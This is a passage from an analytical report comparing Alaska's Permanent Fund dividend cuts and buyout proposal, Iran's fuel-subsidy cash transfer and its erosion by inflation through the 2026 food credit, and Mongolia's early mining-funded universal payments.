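The dividend cut does slightly worse than the taxes for two reasons. First, poorer households spend nearly all of any extra dollar, so local businesses lose more when the state takes a dollar from a poorer household than from a rich one. Second, outsiders pay part of most taxes. Alaskans would pay only about 73 per cent of the sales tax with more exemptions, and visitors, non-resident workers and the federal government would pay the rest. Visitors and non-resident workers do not receive dividends, so cutting the dividend costs them nothing.

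Dividend cuts hurt families with children particularly badly. A study by Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of ways to close what was then a $3 billion budget gap found that households with children would lose about 2.5 times as large a share of their per-person income from a dividend cut as households without children (ISER 2017). Children receive dividends but earn no wages, so a large family depends more on the payment than a couple with the same earnings.

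These studies are strong evidence that a dividend cut is harder on poor people than a tax that raises the same amount. They are much weaker evidence on whether it is worse than cutting services. Watson and colleagues did not estimate how spending cuts would affect rich and poor households, and in their model the money saved fills a deficit and benefits no one. In the table, a broad spending cut eliminates nearly three times as many jobs as a dividend cut. The short-run model also leaves out people's reactions, such as moving away or shopping elsewhere.

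Dunleavy's office, which wanted larger dividends, paid for the 2026 study. The researchers say the office had no influence on their conclusions, and the regressive effect follows from simple arithmetic in any case.

In 2016, Knapp and colleagues pointed to another option, saving less of the fund's earnings. This would not harm the economy in the short run, but the fund would grow more slowly and earn less later. The state has since done this to some extent, by using earnings it previously left in the fund to pay for services.

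### Unaffordable promise or hidden tax

Legislators who voted for small dividends mostly argued that the formula no longer matched the state's income. Representative Jeremy Bynum, one of the three Republicans who helped remove the $3,800 dividend, said the numbers "still need to match". The Juneau Independent reported that Senator Lyman Hoffman made the same point about the final $1,200 dividend. A larger payment would have created a deficit, and legislators would have needed a three-quarters vote to use savings to cover it.

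Others put schools first. The House's 2026 budget added $148 million for public schools, and Representative Zack Fields said that nothing mattered more for keeping people in Alaska than stabilizing the school system. In *Alaska's Biggest Fiscal Hurdle*, Hall (2026), a state representative, argued for schools on legal grounds. The constitution obliges the state to provide public education, but the section that created the Permanent Fund does not contain the word "dividend". Hall is right about the text, though the constitution also does not say how much to spend on schools.

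Critics reply that the legislature has singled out the dividend. Minutes of the Alaska House Finance Committee (2025) support this claim, recording that in fiscal year 2025 the legislature funded every other statewide operating item, such as help with school debt, at the level set in law.

Critics also call the cut a tax. Keithley (2026), in *The Friday column*, puts the gap between the formula and the 2026 payment at about $1.8 billion and quotes Berman's description of the cut as "the most regressive tax ever proposed". Calling it a tax assumes that the formula amount already belonged to residents. They have had no legal right to it since the 2017 ruling, so in law the cut is a decision not to spend. The distinction hardly matters for a household's finances, because a family that expected $3,800 a person and received $1,000 is $2,800 a person worse off either way.

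In *Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska’s response*, Keithley (2026) compares the dividend with the investment income of wealthy families. Using census data for 2010 to 2024, he finds that the richest tenth of Alaskan households got 9.5 per cent of their income from interest, rents and similar sources, while the rest got 3.2 per cent. The dividends the state paid closed about 46 per cent of that gap. He estimates that full dividends from 2016 onwards would have closed about 73 per cent.

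House Minority Leader DeLena Johnson had a different objection. She said that if legislators leave the dividend out of a draft budget, they feel less pressure to hold down spending and "we're just going to spend it". Hammond had also expected the dividend to restrain politicians. But Watson and colleagues show that the state's general spending, adjusted for inflation, was $2.6 billion lower in fiscal year 2026 than in 2016. Lower dividends accounted for $1 billion of the fall, and a smaller operating budget, which pays for day-to-day services, for the other $1.6 billion.

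An income tax would have spread the cost more fairly by the economists' measure, and Walker had suggested one alongside the dividend cuts, but Alaska still had no personal income tax in 2026. Legislators could cut the dividend by putting a smaller number in the yearly budget, without tax forms or a new law, which probably helps explain why they kept doing it.

### Walker's $10,000 buyout

In June 2026 Walker, who was running for governor again, proposed ending the dividend with a single payment of $10,000 to each eligible resident. More than 618,000 people had applied for the 2025 dividend, so KYUK put the cost at about $6.2 billion, roughly the amount the earnings reserve would have left after two years of planned transfers. Walker wanted to ask residents about the plan on the 2027 dividend application and take it to the legislature only if they were overwhelmingly in favour.

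His running mate, Randy Hoffbeck, said the formula called for "financially impossible" dividends and that the yearly argument over them was crowding out everything else. In *A PFD proposal, not a mandate*, Walker and Hoffbeck (2026) argued that the payout would shrink the fund by only about 7.5 per cent, which normal market growth could replace fairly quickly. After that, the whole draw could go to schools, roads, ferries and other services.

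Hoffbeck estimated that the state would gain about $1 billion a year from 2028, which looks too high if the alternative is a $1,000 dividend. The 2026 dividend cost $674 million, and taking $6.2 billion out of the fund would eventually reduce a 5 per cent draw by $310 million a year, leaving a lasting gain of about $364 million a year. The gain would be larger in the first few years because the five-year average would take time to reflect the withdrawal. Hoffbeck's estimate is closer to the cost of the $1,500 dividend that the House had approved in April.

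The payout would also nearly empty the account the state draws from. Funding for services would then depend on each year's new investment profits, and Hoffbeck accepted that the plan would "stress" the fund. Tom Begich, a Democrat running against Walker, called the plan "fiscally irresponsible." He compared it to Dunleavy's unfulfilled promise of full dividends, since the legislature decides how much the state pays.

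The offer's value to residents depends on the dividends they expect without it. Someone who invested the $10,000 at 5 per cent would earn $500 a year, half the 2026 dividend and about an eighth of what the formula would have paid. Someone who expected the legislature to keep cutting the dividend might prefer the cash. Children born after the payout and people who moved to Alaska later would get nothing.

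## How overspending and inflation shrank Iran's cash transfer

Iran's government at first gave households money that the law had reserved for industry and the treasury, whereas Alaska's kept money that a formula assigned to residents. Iran paid out more than the reform brought in, then left the payment at 455,000 rials a month as prices rose. By 2017 the payment bought about 30 per cent of what it had in 2010.

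### The reform of December 2010

The Subsidy Reform Law of January 2010 gave the government five years to raise the price of gasoline, diesel and other fuels to at least 90 per cent of their export price in the Persian Gulf. Electricity and water prices had to rise until they covered costs, and subsidies on bread, rice, milk, sugar and some transport would gradually end. Officials estimated that 70 per cent of the old subsidies went to 30 per cent of the population (Karshenas and Tabatabai, 2019, *Universal Basic Income by Default*).

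The government originally wanted to pay only poorer households. In late 2008 it asked families about their income and assets and sorted them into three groups. The poorest 40 per cent would get the most, the next 30 per cent somewhat less, and the richest 30 per cent nothing. So many people objected to the group they were put in that the government dropped the plan and made everyone eligible for the same amount. The money went to the head of each household, usually a man, in proportion to its size.

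People also had to believe that the cash would arrive. From 19 October 2010 the government deposited two months of payments in household bank accounts, province by province, but blocked withdrawals until the day prices rose. Guillaume and colleagues, one of whom was the deputy minister in charge of the reform, thought these visible deposits made the reform almost irreversible, because many families were waiting for the price increase that would release their money. Ahmadinejad announced the increase on television on the evening of 18 December, and the new fuel prices took effect after midnight.

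The price of rationed gasoline rose from 1,000 to 4,000 rials a litre, and the price above the ration rose from 4,000 to 7,000. The full price of diesel rose from 165 to 3,500 rials, though farmers and truckers could buy some at 1,500. Bread prices doubled. Electricity now cost 270 rials per kilowatt-hour for the first 100 and 2,100 per kilowatt-hour above 600, which protected small users.

The price rises caused little unrest. Bolivia and Pakistan also tried to raise energy prices within days of Iran's reform, and both gave up after public opposition. The cash probably explains much of the difference, but Iranian officials had also warned people not to protest, stockpiled consumer goods and imposed price controls on most products.

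### A year's revenue in three months

Parliament had wanted a slower reform and limited the extra revenue in the first year to 200 trillion rials, or $20 billion, half the $40 billion the government had asked for. Households could receive up to half of the net proceeds, with 30 per cent going to help producers cope with higher energy costs and 20 per cent to the government. Karshenas and Tabatabai estimate that these rules allowed at most about $17 a person each month. Guillaume and colleagues describe the households' half as a minimum, but the law allocated the other half to producers and the government.

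The government could pay $45 a month instead of $17 because it waited until December to raise prices. The revenue limit applied to the whole Iranian year, which ended in March 2011, regardless of how many months the new prices were in force. The government could therefore raise a year's permitted revenue in about three months and distribute it over the same period. Half of $20 billion, shared among 75 million people, is $133 each. That comes to $44 a month over three months, but only $11 a month over twelve, which is even lower than Karshenas and Tabatabai's figure.

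Officials had some good reasons to want a large price increase. They thought a smaller one would barely reduce fuel use and that inflation would soon cancel it. According to *Iran's subsidy reform from promise to disappointment* (Salehi-Isfahani 2014), earlier attempts at gradual increases had stalled after a year because petrochemical firms, carmakers and other heavy energy users found ways to postpone the next step. A transfer of $17 a month was also only about 5 per cent of the minimum wage, perhaps too little to win public support.

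The government had to keep paying $45 after the first three months. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi, using reports by Iran's parliament, put the cost for 2011 at 393 trillion rials, or about $39 billion. The price increases would have had to raise nearly $80 billion a year for half of the proceeds to cover that. Guillaume and colleagues estimated that the increases removed only $50 billion to $60 billion of annual subsidies.

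In the first year the transfers came to 6.1 per cent of GDP. According to IMF estimates cited by Karshenas and Tabatabai, the Targeted Subsidy Organization, which ran the payments, had a deficit of about 1.6 per cent of GDP. The government borrowed from the central bank to cover it. Households received their money every month, but little or nothing remained for industry and the treasury. The government had selected 7,000 companies for help in adapting to expensive energy. Without enough of that help, producers passed their higher costs on to customers or went on receiving cheap energy.

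The shortfall continued in 2012/13, when the programme earned 303 trillion rials and paid households 413 trillion, according to Salehi-Isfahani. If the government had given households half of the programme's earnings, each person would have received about 168,000 rials a month, or $17 at the 2010 exchange rate. This is the same amount that Karshenas and Tabatabai thought the law originally allowed.

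Estimates of how far the payments exceeded the new revenue vary widely. Salehi-Isfahani puts the excess at about a third. *Fiscal policy, inequality, and poverty in Iran* (Enami, Lustig and Taqdiri, 2019) quotes an Iranian news agency's estimate that payments in the first 18 months were almost double the revenue. Karshenas and Tabatabai report that households received about 90 per cent of the total proceeds, which would mean there was no shortfall. The estimates differ partly because state-owned utilities kept the money from their higher tariffs to cover losses and pay for investment. That money counted as proceeds of the reform but never reached the office that paid households.

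A fixed cash payment also left the state more exposed to a fall in the oil price. When export prices fell, the old subsidies cost less because the government gave up less revenue by selling fuel cheaply at home, but the cost of the cash payment stayed the same.

### Early gains for poor households

The payment was very large for the poorest families. Karshenas and Tabatabai estimate that in 2011 it equalled 42 per cent of spending for the poorest tenth of urban households and 80 per cent for the poorest tenth of rural households. For the richest tenth, it was 5 per cent in urban areas and 10 per cent in rural areas.

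Djavad Salehi-Isfahani, Bryce Stucki and Joshua Deutschmann studied the transfer's first three months using Iran's national household survey. The survey did not yet ask about the transfer, so they had to infer which families received it. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi report that the study found 9.7 per cent of people were poor, down from 11.1 per cent in the same months a year earlier. Karshenas and Tabatabai quote a larger fall from the same study, of 4.7, presumably in percentage points.

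The 2011/12 survey did ask households how much they received. Enami and colleagues took its sample of about 38,500 households, subtracted the transfer from each household's after-tax income, and counted how many more people fell below a poverty line of $4 a day, adjusted for price differences between countries. They found that 10.6 per cent of Iranians were poor with the transfer and 22.5 per cent would have been poor without it. (The paper's introduction gives 12 and 22 per cent.) The transfer roughly halved rural poverty, from 44 to 23 per cent.

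Fuel and bread prices had already risen by the time of the survey, so the 22.5 per cent figure applies to an Iran in which the government raised prices but paid no transfers. That is one reason the effect is much bigger than the year-to-year change in the three-month study. We can't learn much from it about poverty under the old subsidies, or about whether the reform as a whole reduced poverty. Enami and colleagues also left out changes in how people worked or spent.

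Salehi-Isfahani found that actual poverty, measured at $5 a day, fell from 10.2 per cent in 2009 to 5.1 per cent in 2012, although the economy was doing badly. Over the same period, spending per person rose by 30 per cent near the bottom, stayed about the same in the middle and fell by 7 per cent near the top. He argues that these changes are hard to explain without the cash transfer. The pattern fits an equal payment very well, but poverty had already dropped to 7.8 per cent in 2010, when the transfer ran for only the last three months of the Iranian year, so something else probably helped.

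Mokhtari and Ghoddusi tried to separate the effect of the reform from that of the economic crisis that followed. They divided Iranians into tenths by spending and used the eighth tenth from the bottom as a comparison, because the cash it received roughly equalled the extra it paid for energy and bread. Over the next three years, the seventh tenth's share of national spending rose by 0.3 percentage points relative to the eighth's, while the ninth's fell by 0.6 points. If the crisis hit these neighbouring groups about equally, the reform caused the difference.

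This is good evidence that the reform moved money from richer to poorer people. It does not show that the average family was better off, because the shares add up to 100 per cent even if everyone spends less. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi cite a study by Zarepour and Wagner, which concluded that the reform cut household consumption by 7 to 9 per cent and that the cash did not fully make up for the lost subsidies. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi reply that earlier studies often failed to account for sanctions, and that an average hides the gains of the poor.

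### How a fixed payment lost its value

The government did not index the transfer to inflation. The table uses Karshenas and Tabatabai's figures for urban prices. The last column converts their index of the transfer's real value into 2010 rials.

| Year | Price index | Rise over the year | Real value of 455,000 rials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 | | 455,000 |
| 2011 | 121 | 21% | 375,000 |
| 2012 | 158 | 31% | 287,000 |
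| 2013 | 214 | 35% | 213,000 |
| 2014 | 247 | 15% | 184,000 |
| 2015 | 276 | 12% | 165,000 |
| 2016 | 301 | 9% | 151,000 |
| 2017 | 331 | 10% | 137,000 |

The cash transfer had lost more than half of its real value by 2013. It kept losing value after inflation slowed, because prices were still rising.

Enami and Lustig (2018), in *The Wrecking Force of Inflation*, measured how this affected poverty. They report that prices rose by 136.5 per cent in the years after 2011/12 and that the transfer lost nearly half of its real value. These two figures are inconsistent if the payment was fixed. After a 136.5 per cent price rise, a fixed sum buys 100/236.5, or 42 per cent, of what it did before, a loss of 58 per cent.

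The difference arises because Enami and Lustig took the amounts that households reported in each year's survey and adjusted them for inflation, rather than dividing 455,000 rials by the price level. For the transfer to keep just over half of its value, the reported amounts must have risen by at least 18 per cent.

Their own results show this. They estimate that the transfer reduced poverty by 11.3 percentage points in 2011/12 and by 12.2 points in 2012/13, even though prices had risen steeply in between. A fixed payment that had lost value could not have had a larger effect. According to Mokhtari and Ghoddusi's figures, the government's total payout grew by less than 7 per cent between 2011 and 2015, so households may have reported their payments more completely in later surveys. For someone who received 455,000 rials throughout, the payment lost 58 per cent of its value.

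By 2015/16 the transfer reduced poverty by only 6.4 percentage points, about 40 per cent less than it had originally. In rural areas the reduction fell from 21.3 to 10.8 points. Enami and Lustig isolated the transfer's effect by holding wages, taxes and everything else at 2011/12 levels. Under that assumption, the share of people in poverty rose from 9.4 to 14.3 per cent. The loss would have been larger if they had used a fixed transfer of 455,000 rials.

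Inflation also largely undid the price reform, which was supposed to end cheap fuel. The higher of the two gasoline prices was worth about 70 US cents a litre in 2010 but only 25 cents in 2014, because the government had left it at 7,000 rials while the currency fell. The transfer was also hard to index because its main source of funding was a set of prices fixed in rials, so raising the payment with inflation would have meant raising fuel prices repeatedly.

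Ahmadinejad wanted to raise energy prices further and promised to increase the transfer fivefold. According to Salehi-Isfahani, the promise convinced even many of his own supporters in parliament not to let him raise prices again. His successor, Hassan Rouhani, increased energy prices in 2014 but left the transfer unchanged.

The freeze saved the state a great deal of money. Total payments rose from 393 trillion rials in 2011 to 420 trillion in 2018, but fell by about two thirds after inflation. Despite some removals, about 90 per cent of the population still received the transfer in 2018. Karshenas and Tabatabai conclude that Rouhani's government was in effect "letting the programme bleed to death gradually". The government regarded the programme as a burden but could not easily abolish it, because poorer families had come to depend on the cash as other prices rose.

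### What caused the inflation

The price reform caused some of the inflation directly. Enami and colleagues say that removing the subsidies raised prices by about 21 per cent. That increase alone would cut the real value of a fixed payment by 17 per cent, but the transfer had lost 70 per cent of its real value by 2017.

Salehi-Isfahani used monthly price data to look for causes of inflation other than the reform. Inflation jumped to an annual rate of about 40 per cent within three months of the reform. It surged again when sanctions restricted Iran's oil exports, and once more after the rial collapsed in late September 2012. After each surge it fell back towards the 15 to 20 per cent that Iran had averaged over the previous two decades. If the reform had been the main cause throughout, inflation would probably not have fallen during 2011 and then surged again when the sanctions and the currency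 collapse hit.

The government regularly printed money to finance its spending, which made inflation worse. The transfer programme contributed to this, with a deficit of around 1 to 2 per cent of GDP a year, but a low-income housing programme called Maskan Mehr contributed more. Maskan Mehr, also financed by printing money, had cost 500 trillion rials, nearly twice the transfer programme's deficit over three years.

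Sanctions did more damage to the budget than the transfer did. The IMF estimated that government revenue fell by about 10 percentage points of GDP after 2010/11, mostly while oil exports were falling. Despite spending cuts, a budget surplus of 3 per cent of GDP became a deficit of 1 per cent in 2013/14, or about 2¼ per cent including the Targeted Subsidy Organization. The IMF's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2014) found that the fall in the rial and high inflation had significantly undermined the reform and partly reversed the change in relative prices.

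Karshenas and Tabatabai doubt that the transfer itself was very inflationary. They argue that most of the cash came from people paying more for energy, so it moved spending power between households and added much less to the total. They also point out that household consumption made up 45.6 per cent of all domestic spending in 2010/11, slightly less than the 46.4 per cent of a year earlier. The first argument is reasonable for the part of the transfer funded by higher energy prices, but it does not apply to the part that the central bank financed. The consumption figures are weak evidence because the transfer began only about three months before the Iranian year 2010/11 ended.

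None of these studies can show what percentage of the inflation each cause produced. Salehi-Isfahani acknowledges that this would require a good estimate of what would have happened without the reform, and sanctions tightened too soon afterwards for anyone to observe that. The causes also affected one another. Lower oil exports weakened the rial and left a budget shortfall, which the government covered by printing money. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi's comparison of neighbouring groups is useful for studying inequality, but it cannot separate the causes of a price rise that affected everyone. Enami and Lustig avoided the problem by taking the inflation as given.

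The uncertainty matters less for the transfer than it might seem, because given Iran's history of inflation, a payment fixed in rials was always likely to lose most of its value within a decade. The crisis made the payment shrink faster. Without it, at Iran's usual inflation of 15 to 20 per cent a year, the payment would have lost between 34 and 42 per cent of its value in three years, compared with an actual loss of 53 per cent by 2013. After seven years it would have lost between 62 and 72 per cent, and the actual loss was 70 per cent.

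Another currency crisis followed in 2018, when the United States withdrew from the nuclear agreement with Iran. By the end of the year a dollar cost more than 100,000 rials on the unofficial market, and the monthly payment was worth less than $5, down from $45 when the transfers began. Karshenas and Tabatabai describe this as a real decline of about 90 per cent, but the rial had fallen against the dollar faster than prices had risen in Iran. Mokhtari and Ghoddusi's figures imply that the payment of 455,000 rials still bought about a quarter of what it had in 2010.

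## Removing recipients and replacing the payment in Iran

Between 2008 and 2018 Iranian governments repeatedly tried to restrict the cash transfer to only poorer households, but removed few people. Later they introduced new transfers as they cut other subsidies. The newest, a monthly food credit launched in January 2026, lost about half its value within a year, and by November the government was taking it away from millions of people.

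### The 2016 law and the people it removed

When protests made the government abandon the three income groups it had drawn up in 2008, it described universal payment as temporary. Karshenas and Tabatabai say this left officials free to return to targeting once they had a better way of telling rich from poor. In 2013, Rouhani's government promised to continue the payments, though perhaps eventually only for "needy" households. Little changed for about the next two years.

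In April 2016 a parliament dominated by Rouhani's opponents and nearing the end of its term passed a law that capped total cash payments and limited them to the needy. Meeting the cap would mean excluding about 24 million people, or 30 per cent of recipients, and the law left the government to choose whom to cut. Many Iranians saw the law as a trap, because Rouhani would have to remove so many people a year before a presidential election.

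The government delayed and removed only about 5 million people. It had to restore 1.5 million of them after they complained that officials had misapplied vague criteria. The net reduction of 3.5 million was about a seventh of what the law implied. In 2016 alone, the government removed 840,000 people and restored 60 per cent of them.

Officials planned to exclude millions more recipients in 2018, then quietly dropped the idea after unrest in about a hundred cities that January. On 27 June the government announced that it would stop paying the richest 30% of recipients, except in rural and nomadic areas. Two days later its spokesman denied it.

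Inflation saved the state more money than these removals did. Paying 3.5 million people 455,000 rials a month each costs about 19 trillion rials a year, less than 5 per cent of what the government spent on the transfer in 2018. One year of inflation at 10 per cent, the rate in 2017, reduced the transfer's real cost by 9 per cent.

Letting inflation erode the payment was also easier politically than removing recipients. A family removed from the list loses the whole payment at once, may know similar families who still receive it, and can file a complaint. Inflation reduces the payment's value by the same proportion for everyone, and no official has to decide who loses.

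### New transfers for lost subsidies

After the United States left the nuclear agreement in 2018, the Iranian government sold dollars to importers of food and other basic goods at a fixed rate far below the market price. Tajmazinani (2024), in *Challenges for Food Subsidy Reform*, puts the amount at about $100 billion over four years. As with the old fuel subsidy, the state gave up income to keep prices low for households. But importers could resell the dollars or charge full prices and keep the difference. Ida Nikou, writing for the Middle East research group MERIP in January 2026, describes allegations that one tea importer diverted much of the billions of dollars it received.

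The government ended the preferential rate in May 2022 and raised the cash payment to compensate. The original 455,000 rials had been worth only about $1.50 in 2021, according to *Social protection in Iran* (Haji Hosseini and Bilo, 2022). The new payment was 4 million rials (about $14) a month for people in the poorest 30% of the population and 3 million (about $10) for the next 60%. Tajmazinani notes that the government again did not index the payment.

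In September 2023 the government added electronic food vouchers, called Kalabarg. They were intended for the poorest 30 per cent of the population but reached about 75 per cent, according to the World Bank's *Poverty & Equity Brief* (2024). The brief attributes the fall in poverty between 2020 and 2022, from 29.3 to 21.9 per cent at a poverty line of $6.85 a day, partly to increases in cash transfers and partly to higher wages and pensions.

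The government tried again to shrink the cash programme in 2025. IranWire's *Iran to cut cash subsidies for 27 million people* reports that the government, citing a budget deficit, had already cut off 7 million of the 27 million. Ali Kord, a member of parliament, warned that the cuts could cause protests even though the payments were small.

By this time importers were buying cheap dollars again, paying 285,000 rials for a dollar that cost about 1.42 million on the open market, according to NIAC's *Iran Moves to End Preferential Exchange Rates*. The government decided to end this rate for most essential goods and give households a food credit instead.

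The government announced the credit on 4 January 2026, after a week of protests over the falling currency. Each person would get 10 million rials (about $7) a month for four months, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iranians to Receive Monthly Payment Amid Economic Woes, Protests*. People could spend it only on basic foods at participating shops. Existing cash payments continued.

The new credit covered nearly 80 million people, up from about 60 million in earlier rounds of vouchers. Financial Tribune's *Iran Rolls Out Support Plan With Nationwide Food Voucher Credit* explains that eligibility depended mainly on whether a person had received cash at the end of the Iranian year 1403, in March 2025. Government employees and retirees qualified regardless of income. Nearly 10 million of the roughly 16 million people who were not receiving cash by then got the credit.

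The credit did not end the protests, which grew into mass demonstrations that lasted for weeks. Nikou cites estimates that the government had killed thousands of people by mid-January. In 2010 families had seen two months of much larger payments in their accounts before prices rose, but in January 2026 the loss of cheap dollars pushed up prices just as the credit arrived. Food prices rose by about 14 per cent that month, according to Financial Tribune's *Food Basket Absorbs 86% of Iranian Household Income Despite Vouchers*.

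### The food credit in wartime

The government had promised to raise the credit in proportion to prices. War with the United States and Israel began within weeks, and by May consumer prices in cities were 77 per cent higher than a year earlier. Tehran Bureau (2026) reported that in spring 2025, 10 million rials bought a kilogram of veal shank, two kilograms of chicken, cooking oil, milk, cheese and sugar. In June 2026 a mother of two in Tehran said the same amount was enough for two cartons of milk and a pack of cheese.

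*Iranians struggle to buy food as war drives up prices* (Ameri, 2026) quotes an economist who put the cost of one person's minimum calories at more than 70 million rials a month. The credit covered less than a seventh of that. On 8 June, government spokeswoman Fatemeh Mohajerani said the government would like to raise the credit but that this was "not currently feasible".

Officials announced cheaper substitutes, including a 10 per cent discount on one producer's dairy goods. In July the Persian-language broadcaster Radio Farda quoted a member of parliament as saying the government had expanded the list of eligible goods from 11 to dozens instead of raising the credit. Some shops were also offering bottled water.

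The credit's funding should have kept up with inflation better than the fuel prices that funded the 2010 transfer. Paying 80 million people cost 800 trillion rials a month. In January, each dollar that the state sold at the market price instead of the preferential rate brought in about 1.1 million extra rials, so selling roughly $700 million a month would have covered the cost. As the rial falls, each dollar brings in more rials, which could pay for a larger credit. But the war disrupted the oil exports that earn the state its dollars. The disruption probably helps explain why the government broke its promise, though the government did not publish accounts that would confirm this.

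The US naval blockade then cost Iran $3 billion to $4 billion a month in oil income from July, according to the news site IsraelInfo (2026), citing the Washington Post and Wall Street Journal. In October officials discussed a larger credit. Asgari (2026), writing on the Iranian site Kiyan Online, complained that an increase of 5 million rials would not buy a single chicken. On 26 October Mohajerani said the government was still preparing an increase, according to Republika's *Blokade AS Cekik Ekonomi, Iran Siapkan Kupon Pangan Lebih Besar* (2026).

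Meanwhile the government tightened the eligibility rules. *Iran Regime’s Unfulfilled Food Voucher Promises Leave Millions Facing Exclusion* (Miller, 2026), published on an opposition website, said that 15 million people might lose their vouchers. That figure may be unreliable, but by late November IsraelInfo also reported that millions had lost them. The government had restricted cheap bread in seven of Iran's 31 provinces and cheap petrol in 11. It did not change the basic petrol price, because an increase in November 2019 had set off protests in more than a hundred cities.

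Urban consumer prices rose by 85.8 per cent in the year to 21 November, according to an Al Jazeera article in the Dominican Republic Post, *‘It’s humiliating’* (2026). Food prices rose by 112.6 per cent in the year to October. At that rate, 10 million rials buys as much food as 4.7 million did a year earlier. By comparison, the 2010 transfer took about three years to lose half its value.

ABC News' *War-weary Iranians face cuts in electricity, heating gas and even bread* (2026) reports that a dollar cost 3 million rials by 29 November. The table shows what each monthly payment was worth in dollars when it began and what the same number of rials would be worth at that rate.

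| Payment per person | When it began | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 455,000 rials in cash, 2010 | $45 | $0.15 |
| 3 million rials in cash, 2022 | about $10 | $1.00 |
| 4 million rials in cash, 2022 | about $14 | $1.33 |
| 10 million rials in food credit, 2026 | about $7 | $3.33 |

### Poor data or political risk

The removals may also have failed because the government did not know who was rich. In 2008 it relied on families to report their own income and assets. It created a national welfare database only in February 2012, more than a year after the transfers began. After 2016 it had to restore a large share of the people it had removed, which suggests that officials often chose the wrong people. Tajmazinani found that weaknesses in the database still caused targeting errors in the 2022 scheme and made people distrust it. Kord pointed out that ownership records are unreliable in remote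 border areas, where many people lack identity documents and can't register property or vehicles in their own names.

Haji Hosseini and Bilo give more weight to politics. By May 2022 the database combined more than 60 sources and held over 95 per cent of the intended information, although some was out of date. Yet they write that attempts to remove the wealthiest had failed "mainly due to political reasons".

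The timing of the government's decisions supports them. It abandoned the 2018 exclusions after unrest, and during the protests of January 2026 it extended the food credit to nearly 10 million people who were not receiving cash payments. Better income data would not have changed either decision. The government was also willing to use its imperfect data in 2022 to sort people into income groups and decide how much more each group would get. Mistakes did it less harm when nearly everyone's payment was going up.

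Still, unreliable data made removing recipients riskier. If the government wrongly cuts off a poor family, the public is likely to sympathize with that family, and richer families gain a reason to dispute their own exclusion. More accurate records would probably have reduced complaints, but millions of correctly excluded families would still have lost money.

### Whether payments fade instead of ending

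Karshenas and Tabatabai concluded in 2019 that a universal payment is very hard to stop once it has begun, because recipients across the country resist its removal. They added that a government can let inflation erode the payment if it did not present it as a citizen's right from the start. Nikou is more critical, and regards Iran's price reforms as austerity measures that replace subsidies and services with cash that soon loses its value.

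Iran's record up to 2018 fits the first part of their claim well. The cash programme has also lasted, and still paid more than 70 million people at the start of 2026. But about 16 million others no longer received it, and millions more lost their food vouchers that autumn. Mongolia went back from paying all its citizens to paying for children, which is another reason to doubt that universal payments are nearly impossible to end.

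Inflation may have made the later removals easier, since people have less reason to fight for a payment worth a dollar or two. Repression is at least as plausible an explanation. IsraelInfo reported no mass protests over the November cuts, and Iranians interviewed by the Washington Post spoke of exhaustion and fear after the killings in January. We can't tell how people would have reacted to the cuts if protesting had been safer.

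The part about rights is harder to test, because Iran never presented its transfers as a right. Alaska gives some reason to doubt it. Many residents there regarded the dividend as their share of the state's oil wealth, and a formula in law set its size, yet the legislature paid far less once it needed the money. In January 2026 Iran's government promised to raise the food credit with prices, which was close to indexation, but it broke that promise within five months. Calling a payment a right would probably protect its value only if people could enforce an increase and the state had the income to pay for it.

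## Mongolia's payments promised ahead of mining revenue

Mongolia's two main parties chose the size of its universal payment during an election campaign, before the copper mine that was supposed to help fund it had opened. The government then borrowed to pay every citizen from 2010 to mid-2012, and the state did not pay off the debt until 2019. In late 2026, politicians were again preparing to distribute mining income that the state had not yet received.

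### How two parties set the amount

In the 2004 parliamentary campaign, the opposition Democratic Party promised 10,000 tugriks (about $8.30) a month for every child. The governing Mongolian People's Revolutionary Party (MPRP) offered 500,000 tugriks to newlyweds and to families with a newborn, according to the Natural Resource Governance Institute's *Mining Lessons From Mongolia’s Many Revenue-Sharing Experiments*. The close result forced the parties into a coalition, and they found the budget could not cover their promises. They settled on 3,000 tugriks a month per child, which they began paying in January 2005 to poor families with at least three children.

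Officials estimated each family's income from a survey of its circumstances. They wrongly excluded many poor families and included some better-off ones. Some parents could not afford to replace missing documents or travel to the district office. The government dropped the three-child rule in July 2005, and a year later it began paying for all children. From January 2007 the new development fund, which received the windfall tax on mining profits, added 25,000 tugriks a quarter, raising the payment from 36,000 to 136,000 tugriks a year.

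Segal expected an opposition party to adopt a resource dividend to win votes, and the Democratic Party did something close to that in 2004. In 2008 it promised every citizen 1 million tugriks (about $855). The MPRP prime minister objected that the economy could not afford it, but his party soon promised 1.5 million. Neither party explained where the money would come from. Voters did not know whether they would get it once or repeatedly, or whether all of it would be cash.

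Mongolia had about 2.7 million people, so the MPRP's promise came to roughly 4 trillion tugriks, or 65 per cent of GDP according to Yeung and Howes. The MPRP set the amount by raising its rival's figure by half, rather than calculating it from mining revenue.

The MPRP won a narrow majority in June 2008. Allegations of fraud led to protests and violence, and the parties formed another coalition. They put the 1.5 million tugriks into the government's programme for 2008 to 2012, against strong advice from international development institutions. Since both parties had promised cash, we can't infer from the election result how many votes the promises won.

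### An IMF loan and a second fund

Copper prices collapsed in late 2008 and government revenue fell with them. Mongolia took an emergency loan of $187 million from the IMF and agreed in return to end untargeted transfers. Parliament abolished the child payment while preparing the 2010 budget, according to Development Pathways' *Universal child benefits* (2015).

Copper prices had recovered by late 2009, when parliament created the second fund, the Human Development Fund. The government then began paying all citizens, despite its agreement with the IMF. The fund could draw on royalties and company dividends, but also on loans and advance payments from mining projects. The law did not limit how much the fund could pay out or require it to save a minimum. Parliament also abolished the windfall tax in 2009, giving up a source of mining revenue just as it took on a much larger commitment.

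| Period | Recipients | Amount per recipient |
|---|---|---|
| January 2005 to June 2006 | Children in poor families | 3,000 tugriks a month |
| July to December 2006 | All children | 3,000 tugriks a month |
| 2007 to 2009 | All children | 136,000 tugriks a year |
| 2010 | All citizens | 120,000 tugriks for the year |
| January 2011 to June 2012 | All citizens | 21,000 tugriks a month |
| From October 2012 | All children, with a period of targeting before 2019 | 20,000 tugriks a month |
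| From mid-2020 | All children | 100,000 tugriks a month, for at least six months |

The switch in 2010 cut a child's payment from 136,000 tugriks a year to 120,000, because the government was now sharing the money with adults.

### What the fund earned and what it spent

In 2010 the payments cost 324 billion tugriks, almost twice what the Human Development Fund collected in mining dividends, taxes and royalties. The government more than doubled the payment in 2011. According to Yeung and Howes, the fund's spending rose to almost 800 billion tugriks that year, while its mining revenue was about 300 billion.

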